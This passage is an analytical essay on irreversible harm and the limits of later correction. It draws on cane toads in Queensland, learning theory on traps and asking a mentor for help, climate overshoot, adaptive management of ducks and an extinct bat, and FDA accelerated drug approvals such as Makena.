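Sunstein (2008) objects in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that the word "irreversible" covers too much. Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working can't get the afternoon back. A government that builds a highway in May can't use the land for anything else that May, even if it later digs up the road.

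A more useful question is how much of an effect would remain if people later tried to remove it. This share, r, is 0 if they can remove the whole effect and 1 if they can remove none of it. It usually falls as they spend more time and money, but it can rise above 1 if the effect spreads by itself.

Suppose an action would do 10 units of harm a year for 50 years, and people stop it after one year. If the harm ends with the action, they prevent 490 of the 500 units, so correctability is 0.98. If 70% of the yearly harm continues after they stop, they prevent only 147 units, and correctability is 0.29, even though they acted just as quickly.

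People who promise to "reverse" an action may mean that they will stop doing it, that its effects will then stop, or that they will restore the earlier state. The table shows how much these three outcomes can differ.

| Action | Can people stop it? | Do its effects then stop? | Can people restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a street to cars | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes, apart from the lost trade |
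| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | Yes, after 11 weeks | Almost entirely, within weeks | Not for everyone it paralysed |
| Making CFCs | Yes, over some years | No, they destroy ozone for decades | Probably, by about 2066 over the Antarctic |
| Giving DES to pregnant women | Yes | No, daughters fell ill years later | No |

The value of r also depends on which effect someone measures. Foresters can replant a felled forest, and the tree cover may return within a lifetime, but a beetle species that lived only in that forest will not. The loss of trees is largely reversible even though the loss of the species is completely irreversible, so a claim that an action is reversible means little unless it specifies which effect.

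Permanence alone isn't a reason for caution. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, refers to "serious or irreversible damage", which, read literally, would include losing a tooth. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility usually amplifies a harm that is already serious. American courts take a similar approach when asked to halt a project before trial, requiring the harm to be both irreparable and serious.

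Sunstein keeps two narrower meanings. One is the economists' meaning, in which an irreversible choice gives up option value. The other applies to things such as a species or an unspoiled beach, which people do not value in the way they value money. Even generous compensation does not replace a lost species. This second meaning explains why people object so strongly to some permanent losses, but Sunstein accepts that it doesn't settle how much to spend on preventing them. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), a loss also counts as irreparable if what can be done about it is not enough, or perhaps if outsiders can't tell whether it is enough.

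### The toads of Queensland

In the 1930s, beetles were damaging the roots of sugar cane in Queensland, Australia. In 1932, a plant pathologist from the state's sugar research bureau heard at a conference in Puerto Rico that an American toad seemed to be reducing beetle numbers there, according to Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History*. Australians had reason to trust this kind of pest control, because an Argentinian moth they introduced in 1926 had been very successful against prickly pear, an invasive cactus.

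In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist at the bureau, and two colleagues caught 102 toads in Hawaii. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* records that all but one survived the journey to Gordonvale, near Cairns. They bred so fast in their enclosure that the bureau was able to release 2,400 toads on 19 August. It soon released more in neighbouring districts.

The National Museum of Australia says the bureau's entomologists had not tested whether the toads were likely to eat the beetles, or studied what else the toads might do. According to a press report reproduced by the State Library of Queensland, the local beetle spends most of its adult life in trees, so a toad could catch it only during its short time on the ground. The report concluded that only further observation, once the toads had established themselves "in numbers", could show whether they would work.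 It also raised the possibility that they would become a pest.

The trial could therefore give no answer until the toads were too numerous to remove.

Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, warned publicly that the toad could become as great a pest as the rabbit. Eminent scientists called this view "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of bias, according to Live Science's *Everyone Agreed*. The federal health department blocked releases in other districts until September 1936, but even a permanent ban would not have removed the toads already in the wild around Gordonvale.

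The toads did little to control the beetles, and growers later relied on insecticides. In 2009 the toads crossed into Western Australia, having spread about 1,800 kilometres. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Cane toad*, they have seriously affected the ecosystems of northern Australia. Large lizards and northern quolls, which are small marsupial predators, die from eating the poisonous toads.

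Current control efforts mostly try to limit the damage. Volunteers collect adult toads by hand and trap tadpoles. Scientists have released small toads ahead of the main invasion, because a lizard that eats one gets sick but survives, and learns to avoid bigger toads. In Western Australia, conservationists hope to keep toads out of the Pilbara region by closing off artificial water sources in the dry country the toads would have to cross. That would stop part of the spread, but nobody has a way to remove the toads from the rest of the continent.

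A female can lay thousands of eggs at a time, so removing only part of a population has a short-lived effect. If the survivors can multiply tenfold in a year, killing 99% of the population sets it back only two years. Oil doesn't reproduce, so removing 99% of a spill would leave only 1% of it.

### Traps

A trap is a state with no way out, whatever choices come later. Computer scientists who study machine learning have worked out how traps affect learning by trial and error. They measure a learner by its regret, which is how much worse it does than if it had made the best choices from the start.

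Suppose a learner must choose between two actions it has never tried, one of which causes a loss of 1 in every period while the other causes none. If the learner can switch after seeing the result, it makes the mistake at most once. Its total regret is then at most 1, so its average regret per period approaches zero as the number of periods grows.

Now suppose the bad action is a trap. A learner that takes it discovers the mistake immediately but can't undo it, and loses 1 in that period and every later one. Nothing distinguishes the two actions in advance. Let p be the probability that the learner's rule picks the first action. If the first action is the trap, the learner takes it with probability p, and if the second is, with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so over T periods every rule has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the two cases.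 The average regret per period in that case is at least 1/2, however large T is.

A third option of doing nothing would solve the problem only if it forwent no gains. Suppose the good action gains 1 per period, the trap loses 1, and doing nothing yields zero. A learner that never acts has a certain regret of 1 per period. One that picks between the two actions at random has an even chance of a regret of 2 per period or none, so its average regret is also 1.

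*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. More generally, no learning rule can guarantee that average regret will fall towards zero in an environment that may contain traps, without further assumptions. Most researchers assume that the learner can recover from every error. Some instead compare the learner only with the best it could do from its present position. By that standard, a learner in the trap performs perfectly, since nothing it does makes any difference. A government that judged itself only by how well it was managing its toads would be using the same standard.

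Another remedy is a safe fallback. If the learner knows from the start which actions lead to traps, or knows one way of behaving that never leads to one, it can avoid traps while it learns about everything else. For Queensland, leaving the toads in Hawaii would have been such a fallback. But doing nothing isn't always safe. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, the authority could lose the lake's fish for good by leaving the sewage untreated.

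Plaut and colleagues propose a learner that can ask a mentor to show it what they would do in the current situation. It acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones, much as a surgical robot might hand over to a doctor. They prove that the learner's average regret, measured against the mentor's performance, and the rate at which it asks for help both fall towards zero.

The guarantee's proven limit on average regret can shrink very slowly. If situations differ along n dimensions, the limit shrinks in proportion to T raised to the power −1/(2n + 2). To halve it, T must be 16 times as large with one dimension and about four million times as large with ten.

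Asking a mentor for help also has limits when the danger recurs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because one failure ruins everything. A learner with a 99% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. They show that in general a learner must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The learner can become independent only if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods in a world without catastrophes.

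Both remedies require knowledge that people may not have under deep uncertainty. The mentor has to know which actions are safe, and the learner has to recognise when a situation is unlike those it has seen. Nearly all the expert advice the Queensland bureau had favoured the release. The bureau also had a precedent that looked similar, but the moth ate little except cactus, whereas the toad ate almost anything it could swallow.

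### Changing course on the climate

Few real harms rule out all recovery, and economists disagree about how close climate change comes to doing so. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that the probability of extreme climate outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse, a pattern known as a "fat tail". Very unlikely disasters can then account for most of the expected damage. Under certain assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid them, a result that Weitzman calls the "dismal theorem". Weitzman does not take this result literally, but infers from it that any estimate of the value of climate policy depends heavily on guesses about the worst cases.

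Weitzman thinks the problem would be "immensely simpler" if carbon dioxide left the air as quickly as sulphur dioxide does. Society could then wait to learn how bad the warming would be and make a "midcourse correction" if it was heading for disaster. But suppose the concentration of carbon dioxide rises from its preindustrial level of 280 parts per million to 800, and then everyone stops emitting it. Weitzman estimates, from work by the climate scientist Susan Solomon and colleagues, that the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. In the terms used above, r is about 0.7 after a hundred years and 0.4 after a thousand.

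William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, disputes the fat tail in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He uses ice-core records to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, a limit that would keep the expected loss finite. He also studied falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If climate disasters followed the same pattern, the expected loss would be finite unless people's relative risk aversion were at least 4, which he considers higher than normal.

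Weitzman replies to such arguments that cutting off the tail replaces infinity with a very large number, whose size depends on where one makes the cut. The comparison with past disasters is also imperfect, because a country in crisis can trade with other countries and receive aid from them, but the whole world can't.

The two economists' disagreement about correction is harder to establish. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus's *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) argues that the right level of precaution depends partly on society's ability to apply new knowledge. Nordhaus's earlier draft argues, without reference to correction, that a possible disaster matters to a decision only if the decision can change it. An asteroid that nobody could deflect is no reason to choose one policy over another. By the same reasoning,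 if people were certain to correct course before the worst warming arrived, the worst cases would hardly affect how much to emit today.

Weitzman accepts that warming of 10°C would probably take several centuries, because the oceans must first absorb an enormous amount of heat. That delay gives people some time to correct course, but the heat stored in the oceans could also set off other changes, such as releases of methane from the seabed, that continue after emissions stop. I think Weitzman is more convincing on this point as long as the only correction available is to stop emitting. The case for waiting would be stronger if people could also take carbon dioxide out of the air.

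### Going over the limit and coming back

Under the Paris Agreement, governments aim to limit global warming to 1.5°C. Many plans for meeting that goal now depend on an "overshoot", in which the temperature passes the limit for some decades and then falls as people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the damage such a plan would reverse.

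One study ran 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each consistent with present knowledge, on a path where net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero by about 2060 and warming most likely peaks near 1.5°C. In some versions, warming stayed below 1.5°C and no further removal was needed. In a quarter of the versions, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 required a net removal of more than 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 10 billion tonnes a year after 2060. Methods other than planting trees were removing about 2 million tonnes a year at the time of the study, so they would have to grow some 5,000-fold to remove that much on their own.

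These figures could be too low. Schleussner and colleagues note that scientists have little evidence on how the climate responds to net removal, and that their model may miss sudden releases of carbon from thawing ground or burning forests. Storage space may also limit removal. In *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (2025), Matthew Gidden and colleagues excluded underground sites that posed risks to people or the environment, and estimated that filling all the rest with carbon taken from the air would lower the temperature by only about 0.7°C.

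Bringing warming back down to 1.5°C would not restore the earlier climate. Schleussner and colleagues find that each century spent above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres to the sea level in 2300, on top of a rise of about 80 centimetres without any overshoot. They expect the temperature to fall by 0.03 to 0.04°C per decade once net emissions of all greenhouse gases reach zero. At that rate, reversing 0.3°C of warming would take 75 to 100 years. Regional climates may not recover even if the global average does. In both of the detailed models they used, Atlantic currents recovered late, so temperatures around the North Atlantic differed from those in a world without the overshoot, though the size of the difference varied between the models.

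Glaciers respond slowly too. In a 2025 study, Lilian Schuster and colleagues simulated warming that reaches 3°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2300. In 2500 the world's glaciers would still have lost about 11% more of their mass than if warming had never passed 1.5°C.

Slowly lowering the temperature would still avoid about 40 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300, compared with holding it at its peak. A possible decline therefore matters for long-term coastal planning, though nobody can rely on it happening. It matters less to people preparing for effects that would fade as the temperature fell. They have to prepare for the peak, because a later decline might not change their plans unless they are looking at least 50 years ahead, and the European Union's adaptation strategy covers only 30.

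Schleussner and colleagues recommend cutting emissions quickly and building enough capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, in case warming turns out worse than expected. Many existing plans would use most of the sustainable capacity just to bring net emissions to zero. The same plants and forests can't both offset ordinary emissions and serve as the emergency correction.

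## Adaptive management: how often the adjustment was made

The Queensland bureau released its toads before asking what they would do. In adaptive management, managers predict an action's effects before they take it. The record of adaptive management is a good test of premises 2 and 3, because managers who adopt this approach have at least promised to look for errors and correct them.

### The procedure

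*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) sets out six steps. Suppose an agency wants to control a water weed in twenty lakes.

1. Managers and the people affected agree on a goal, such as keeping the weed below 10% of each lake's surface at the lowest cost.
2. They list alternative actions, such as spraying once a year, twice a year or not at all.
3. They turn their disagreements into rival models that make different predictions. If the weed regrows from tubers in the mud, a second spraying should reduce next year's growth. If it drifts in from upstream, a second spraying should make little difference.
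4. They act, perhaps by spraying ten lakes once and ten lakes twice.
5. They measure the weed in every lake on a fixed schedule.
6. They compare the results with the predictions and change the spraying accordingly.

Plain trial and error leaves out the third step. A manager who sprays, sees weed the next summer and sprays again may still get rid of it, but won't find out where it comes from, and so will know little more when it appears in a twenty-first lake.

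Ecologists disagree about where to draw the line between the method's passive and active forms. Walters and Holling say that passive managers improve a single model as results come in, while active managers test several at once. Westgate and colleagues prefer a definition by the ecologist Byron Williams, in which active managers choose their actions partly for what they will learn. A passive manager who believed in the tubers would spray all twenty lakes twice. If the weed then shrank everywhere, the manager would not know whether the spray or a cool summer was the cause. An active manager would spray ten of the lakes only once for comparison, knowing that those ten might do worse for a year. The passive form is cheaper, and it makes sense when better knowledge would hardly improve the results.

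### What the reviews counted

Westgate and colleagues searched in October 2011 for English-language articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation. They found 1,336, of which 61 claimed to carry it out, describing 54 separate projects. According to the review's abstract, published monitoring data supported only 13 of these projects, but the results section reports 27 with quantitative results, of which 13 compared their results with an underlying model. The reviewers scored only five of those 13 as both monitoring regularly and adjusting their practice in response.

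The count of 61 out of 1,336 articles (less than 5%) shows that researchers write about adaptive management far more often than they document doing it, but it doesn't give a success or failure rate. Many of the other articles discussed theory or statistics, or recommended the method in passing, and didn't describe an attempt to manage anything. Another 58 described projects that were still being set up, and many of these were recent. The search also missed agency reports, which may explain why it found no fisheries projects. The 13 projects aren't necessarily successes either, because the reviewers checked whether managers had followed the steps and not whether the wildlife was better off.

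Rist and colleagues found a similar pattern in 187 papers from 2009. Only 15 reported applying adaptive management, and these included, on average, fewer than five of its eight components. One of the components most often left out was repeating the cycle, which is when managers would make the correction. Nine of the 15 claimed success, but none compared its results with what another approach would have achieved.

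Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, comes closer to a failure rate by starting from the number of attempts. In most of the more than 100 attempts, nobody carried out an experimental programme, and the few that did include one had serious problems with monitoring. Walters helped to invent adaptive management and had no obvious reason to belittle it, but applied a strict standard, since a passive programme might be useful without a deliberate experiment. Walters traces most of the failures to three causes: too little money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to do the hard work of planning and running a new programme. Allen and Gunderson (2011), in *Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management*, also conclude that the method has failed "more often than not".

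A newer review, *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023), counted the obstacles described in 65 papers on wildlife. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73% arose in the management process, for example from vague objectives or a shortage of trained staff. Laws and institutions accounted for 14%, and the ecosystem for 13%. These figures show how often researchers mentioned an obstacle, not how much damage it did. Still, they suggest that the complexity of nature is seldom researchers' main complaint.

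Laws can prevent adjustment even when a policy has worked. Legal protection helped Europe's barnacle goose recover from near rarity to abundance in three or four decades, and it is now the most numerous goose in Europe. The same protection bars managers from setting a goal of reducing its numbers, while hunters may still shoot much less common species.

### Ducks: a decision every year

The best-known success is the system for setting duck-hunting rules in the United States. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service introduced it in 1995, at first only for mallards that breed in the middle of the continent (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2006). Biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting reduces the population. Long seasons do little harm if most of the ducks that hunters shoot would have died anyway, but otherwise every duck shot means one fewer the next spring.

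The Service turned these views, along with rival views about breeding, into models that predict the next spring's population. Each model has a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one. After the spring survey, scientists update the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight of model i = wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …),

where wᵢ is the model's old weight and Lᵢ is how probable the survey result would be if that model were right.

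Suppose two models start with equal weights. One predicts 8 million mallards and the other 7 million, and the survey estimate is 7.2 million with a standard error of 0.5 million. This result is about 3.3 times as probable under the second model, so that model's weight rises from 50% to 77%. A second year like the first would raise it to 92%. If the standard error were 1 million, the first year would raise the weight only to 57%. The Service averages the models' forecasts using their updated weights and uses the result to choose a season, from restrictive to liberal.

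Johnson and Pine (2026), in *Governing for Learning*, describe three levels of learning in this programme. The first is the yearly updating. At the second, managers questioned their goal of maximising the sustainable harvest, as they came to see that hunters cared more about taking part in the hunt and enjoying it. The third would be to reform the institutions, for example by bringing together the separate programmes for hunting and habitat. A 2012 plan called for this, but it hasn't happened.

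Johnson has published on the programme for years and is not a neutral judge, but Westgate and colleagues also credit it with answering questions that managers could not have answered any other way. The programme had an unusually good start because the surveys, the models and a joint process for federal and state officials already existed in 1995.

The programme doesn't guarantee plenty of ducks. Mallard numbers fell by 11% in 2026 to 5.9 million, 26% below the long-term average, according to figures reported by HuntingLife. The conservation group Ducks Unlimited reports that present hunting levels are still sustainable according to the models, and expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. Scientists at its briefing blamed drought and the loss of wetlands. If they are right, shorter seasons would do little to help. Many Ducks Unlimited supporters hunt, so the group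 might be expected to favour this explanation, but anyone who doubts it can compare the models' past predictions with the surveys.

In August 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) changed the legal procedure so that one memorandum sets the conditions for three hunting seasons, though officials can update it sooner. In *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons*, the U.S. Department of the Interior promises to keep making harvest decisions "every year". If it does, the change mostly affects paperwork, but if it doesn't, a mistake could last for three seasons instead of one.

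### The bat that people counted until it was gone

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat weighing about four grams that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. It was common in the 1980s. Surveys by Lindy Lumsden and colleagues in the 1990s found that its numbers and range were shrinking, and between 1994 and 2006 the population fell by at least 80%. Researchers suspected introduced snakes, rats, cats and ants, as well as disease, but nobody established the cause.

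By January 2009 only about 20 bats were left, and specialists urged the government to capture some for breeding. The government asked an expert group for advice and approved the capture on 1 July. When the team searched the island in August, it found a single bat and could not catch it. The last recorded call was on 26 August 2009. The International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the species extinct in 2017.

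Premise 2 held in this case, because researchers noticed the decline more than ten years before the extinction. Tara Martin and colleagues concluded in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (2012) that the missing elements were responsive leadership, institutional accountability and a decision made while action was still possible.

Officials could have acted without knowing the cause, since captivity would have protected the bats from snakes, rats, cats and ants. It is unknown whether the bats would have bred there. Two lizard species from the same island, the blue-tailed skink and Lister's gecko, have survived because staff began taking them into captivity in 2009, before they disappeared from the wild, but a bat that catches insects in flight is probably harder to keep than a lizard.

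The two programmes differed in at least four ways.

| | US duck seasons | Christmas Island pipistrelle |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Officials can follow a bad season with a stricter one | The last few bats offered one chance of rescue |
| Trigger | Survey results and model weights point to a type of season | No agreed number of bats at which capture would begin |
| Authority | The agency that studies the results also sets the federal limits | The people counting the bats needed the government's approval to capture them |
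| Funding | Long-running surveys were in place from the start | Surveys went on for years before anyone approved a rescue |

### Triggers

A trigger is an observation, specified in advance, that requires the decision-maker to change course. If the pipistrelle's decline between 1994 and 2006 was steady, the population had halved by about 1999. A rule to begin capture at that point would have given the rescuers ten more years and many more bats. David Lindenmayer, Maxine Piggott and Brendan Wintle argued in 2013 that every conservation monitoring programme should specify triggers and work out how early it could detect a decline. A trigger at half the original population is of little use if the survey can't distinguish a fall of 50% from one of 20%.

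American courts have reached a similar view. Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, use the term "AM-lite" for plans that promise adjustment without the structure needed to learn. They studied 53 court decisions, some of which Indiana University describes in *Study cites gap between theory and practice in natural resource management* (2015). One judge rejected a plan for California's Central Valley irrigation systems because it set no threshold for giving an endangered fish more protection if its habitat declined. Another criticised "vague" promises of action at dams on the Columbia River. A third refused to let officials end legal protection for grizzly bears because the officials' plan for a possible loss of the bears' food consisted of unproven procedures.

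These cases are not a fair sample of all plans, since opponents are more likely to sue over weak ones, but they show that an agency can call a plan adaptive without having decided what would lead it to change the plan. According to a memorandum from the Environmental Defense Fund (2018), courts tend to uphold plans that specify how officials will monitor the results and which thresholds will trigger action.

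A court can make an agency write down a trigger, but someone still has to take the measurements. Fischman points out that agencies need steady funding for monitoring and usually don't get it. In California, a law required an adaptive approach to marine protected areas. Walters recalls in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* that many people took part in choosing the areas, but there was little commitment to finding out whether they worked.

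### Where the method fits

The US Interior Department's technical guide, *Adaptive Management*, by Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009), gives managers nine questions to ask before they start, and advises them to consider another approach if any answer is no. It also describes the conditions that make the method worthwhile. The most important ones for a promise of correction are:

- The decision recurs, either over time or in similar places.
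- The people involved agree on objectives that they can measure.
- They can express their uncertainty as rival models that they can test.
- Monitoring can distinguish between the models soon enough to affect later decisions.
- Managers are free to change what they do, and their actions strongly affect the outcome.
- The agency will pay for monitoring for as long as the programme lasts.

These conditions exclude many hard cases in environmental policy. An agency can remove a dam only once, though it may learn something useful for the next dam. A forest may take decades to respond to a change in management. The guide also warns against learning by experiment when the worst result would be unacceptable, such as an extinction, but notes that doing nothing may be just as risky. By these standards, the pipistrelle was not a candidate for adaptive management in 2009. It might have been one in the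 late 1990s, when managers could have controlled rats in one part of its range and ants in another, and compared the results.

Johnson and Pine, who ask similar questions, recommend adaptive management for recurrent decisions in which managers have a moderate or high degree of control and can reduce their uncertainty by learning. They do not recommend it for "deep" uncertainty, by which they mean that "we don't know what we don't know". This definition doesn't cover disputes over the probabilities of known outcomes, and adaptive management may suit those well. The biologists who disagreed about hunting could give their models equal weights at first and adjust them using survey results, provided that one of the models was roughly right.

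Suppose, in the duck example, that both models are wrong, and the survey finds only 4 million mallards when they predicted 8 million and 7 million. Bayes' rule compares the models only with each other, so the second model's weight rises from 50% to more than 99.99% even though it missed by 3 million birds. To notice the problem, someone has to check how well the best model fits and be willing to look for a new one, because updating can't supply an explanation that nobody has thought of.

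The Interior guide is less clear about this limit. It calls the method most valuable where data are sparse and people complain that the system is too uncertain to model. Its reason is that modelling forces them to state their assumptions. Later, it advises against the method when people understand a system too poorly to design a meaningful experiment. The two passages are compatible if managers can at least name plausible explanations and a measurement that would tell them apart. If they can't, they can still monitor for surprises, but they have no planned way to respond.

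Defenders of adaptive management reply to its poor record by saying that bad execution does not refute a method. Williams, Szaro and Shapiro suggest that many of the failures came from using it on unsuitable problems, and Allen and Gunderson agree that it suits only some problems. Westgate and colleagues add that no other approach is clearly better, and that trial and error can look better merely because it hides the uncertainty. Blaming unsuitable problems is reasonable as long as people judge suitability before the results are in. Otherwise they could call a problem unsuitable whenever a programme failed, and no failure would count against the method. The guide's nine questions allow a fair test, because if the defence is right, programmes that pass them should do better than those that don't. Neither Westgate and colleagues nor Rist and colleagues sorted projects by these questions.

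The defence is less useful to someone who cites adaptive management as a reason to act now, because that person is predicting that a particular agency will carry it out. Johnson and Pine think the failures are "structurally predictable". Officials who admit uncertainty invite criticism, and agencies tend to promote people who follow procedure and avoid conflict. A new political leader or a lawsuit can also override a rule that everyone had accepted.

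Johnson and Pine propose reforms that outsiders could check for, including a written assessment of whether the problem suits the method, a permanent record of each decision and its results, and staff evaluations that reward managers for changing course on good evidence. An agency that already had these reforms in place, and had already paid for several years of surveys, would have a much stronger claim to correctability than one that planned to set them up after acting.

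## Drugs approved on a promise of later trials

Adaptive management mostly depends on agencies choosing to check their own work, but American drug law can require a check. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases before anyone has shown that they help patients, as long as the company then runs a trial to find out. The approvals, deadlines and outcomes are public, so researchers can measure how often a correction follows and how long it takes.

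### Approval on a substitute measure

The FDA created this route, called accelerated approval, during the HIV epidemic, when the usual trials were holding up drugs for people with a fatal disease. Those trials measure how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. For accelerated approval, a company can instead use a surrogate endpoint, a measure that shows an effect sooner and that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. In cancer this is often tumour shrinkage.

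Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that a good surrogate must predict how the outcome will change when a treatment changes the surrogate, not just correlate with the outcome. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer on average, but a drug that shrinks tumours doesn't extend life if they soon grow back, or if its side effects kill as many people as it saves. Neither Congress nor the FDA has defined how likely "reasonably likely" is, according to a review by the health department's Inspector General, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025).

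After approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA grants the drug regular approval. If it fails, the law allows the FDA to withdraw the drug but doesn't require it to, so a failed trial is not quite a trigger for changing course.

The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. In the first ten years, 65% were for infectious diseases, while in the last ten, 83% were for cancer. Of the 111 approvals granted by 2011, 88 had been converted to regular approval and another 5 were still waiting for a trial or a decision, which leaves 18 withdrawn.

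### How late the trials were

Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, looked up every trial that the FDA had required for accelerated approvals between January 2012 and July 2021. Companies had a median of 3.5 years to finish. By September 2021, 100 of the 177 trials were complete or due, and 54 of those were late. Cancer trials were late less often (39 of 84) than trials for other diseases (15 of 16).

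Many of the delays were modest. Half of the 54 late trials had met the requirement by September 2021, typically a year after the deadline. Another 24 were still incomplete, a median of 1.8 years overdue. A few delays are extreme. As of 2023, the final trial report for Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, was planned for 2030, more than two decades after the drug's approval, according to BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with "accelerated approval"*. The problem extends beyond this programme. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Hilzenrath (2026) found that many FDA-ordered studies of drugs and medical devices were behind schedule or overdue.

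Edward Cliff and colleagues at Harvard studied the 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved on the promise of later trials between 2013 and 2017, so that each had at least five years for its trial. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, gives the results. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% had been withdrawn, and 15% were unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Only 43% had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life.

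The FDA had converted 29 uses, but only 20 had shown such a benefit, so at least nine were converted without it. Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) reports that 60% of conversions, including those of newer drugs, again relied on surrogate measures. There can be good reasons for this, since patients with a slow-growing cancer go on to other treatments that blur any difference in survival, and keeping the disease from growing may be worthwhile in itself. But a second surrogate does little to show whether the first was misleading.

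Withdrawals seem to have become faster. Over the same five years of approvals, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, and the FDA made an effort in the early 2020s to remove unproven cancer drugs. Some of the fall is probably an artefact, though. The comparison is based on about ten withdrawals, and Cliff presented it in 2024, when no drug approved in 2017 could yet have taken 9.9 years to come off the market.

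### What a long silence means

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had converted to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.15 years for uses that lengthened patients' lives and 3.70 years for the rest. Drugs that already carried the FDA's most serious safety warning when it approved them took 4.61 years, compared with 2.90 for drugs without it.

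By these figures, a long wait for conversion is evidence against a survival benefit. A third of the 102 uses had a survival benefit. After about 3.4 years, a quarter of those were still waiting for conversion, compared with more than half of the others. So at most one in five of the uses still waiting would turn out to lengthen life.

The delay need not be anyone's fault, because a large benefit shows up sooner and in fewer patients than a small one. Companies may also hurry when they expect good results. Either way, years without results were a mild warning with these drugs, though someone who acts and then hears nothing will be tempted to feel reassured.

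### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it after a trial in 463 women, in which it reduced births before 37 weeks. That trial was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required another trial to find out.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | FDA approves Makena | |
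| 2016 | Original deadline for the confirmatory trial | 5 years |
| March 2019 | Company announces that the trial has failed | 3 years |
| October 2020 | FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 19 months |
| August 2021 | FDA grants the company's request for a hearing | 10 months |
| October 2022 | Hearing | 14 months |
| April 2023 | FDA withdraws Makena | 6 months |

It took eight of the twelve years to learn that the drug had no demonstrable benefit, and the other four to act on that finding. The original plan allowed for about five of those eight years. Even if everyone had kept to the schedule and the FDA had then decided within six months, women would have received Makena for more than five years.

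*FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that, among the 1,708 women in the trial, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on a placebo. The babies in the Makena group also did no better than those in the placebo group.

Approving the drug early caused part of the delay and later gave the company a reason to dispute the trial's result. The confirmatory trial began in November 2009, before the drug was on sale, but the last patient visit was in October 2018 (Brennan 2019, *Makena Withdrawal*). Pink Sheet's *AMAG's Makena* describes the company's complaint that the drug's availability had made it harder to recruit high-risk women in the United States. A woman who can get a drug from her doctor has little reason to join a trial in which she might receive a placebo. Most of the participants came from Russia and Ukraine instead,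 and when the trial failed, the company argued that the result should not count because these women had been at too low a risk.

Witten (2023) rejected that argument in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*. FDA reviewers had looked for a benefit in higher-risk groups and found none. The company's evidence came from 87 of the 1,708 women, a subgroup it chose after seeing the results.

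Several outside advisers at the hearing pointed out that the trial had not proved Makena useless. One said they were back where they had been before any study: "We just don't know." That uncertainty would be a reason to keep a new drug off the market, but the company could present it as a reason to keep selling Makena during another trial. This argument nearly succeeded in 2019, when the advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. In 2022 a different panel voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The company had a strong interest in delay, having earned more than $1 billion from Makena before the trial failed.

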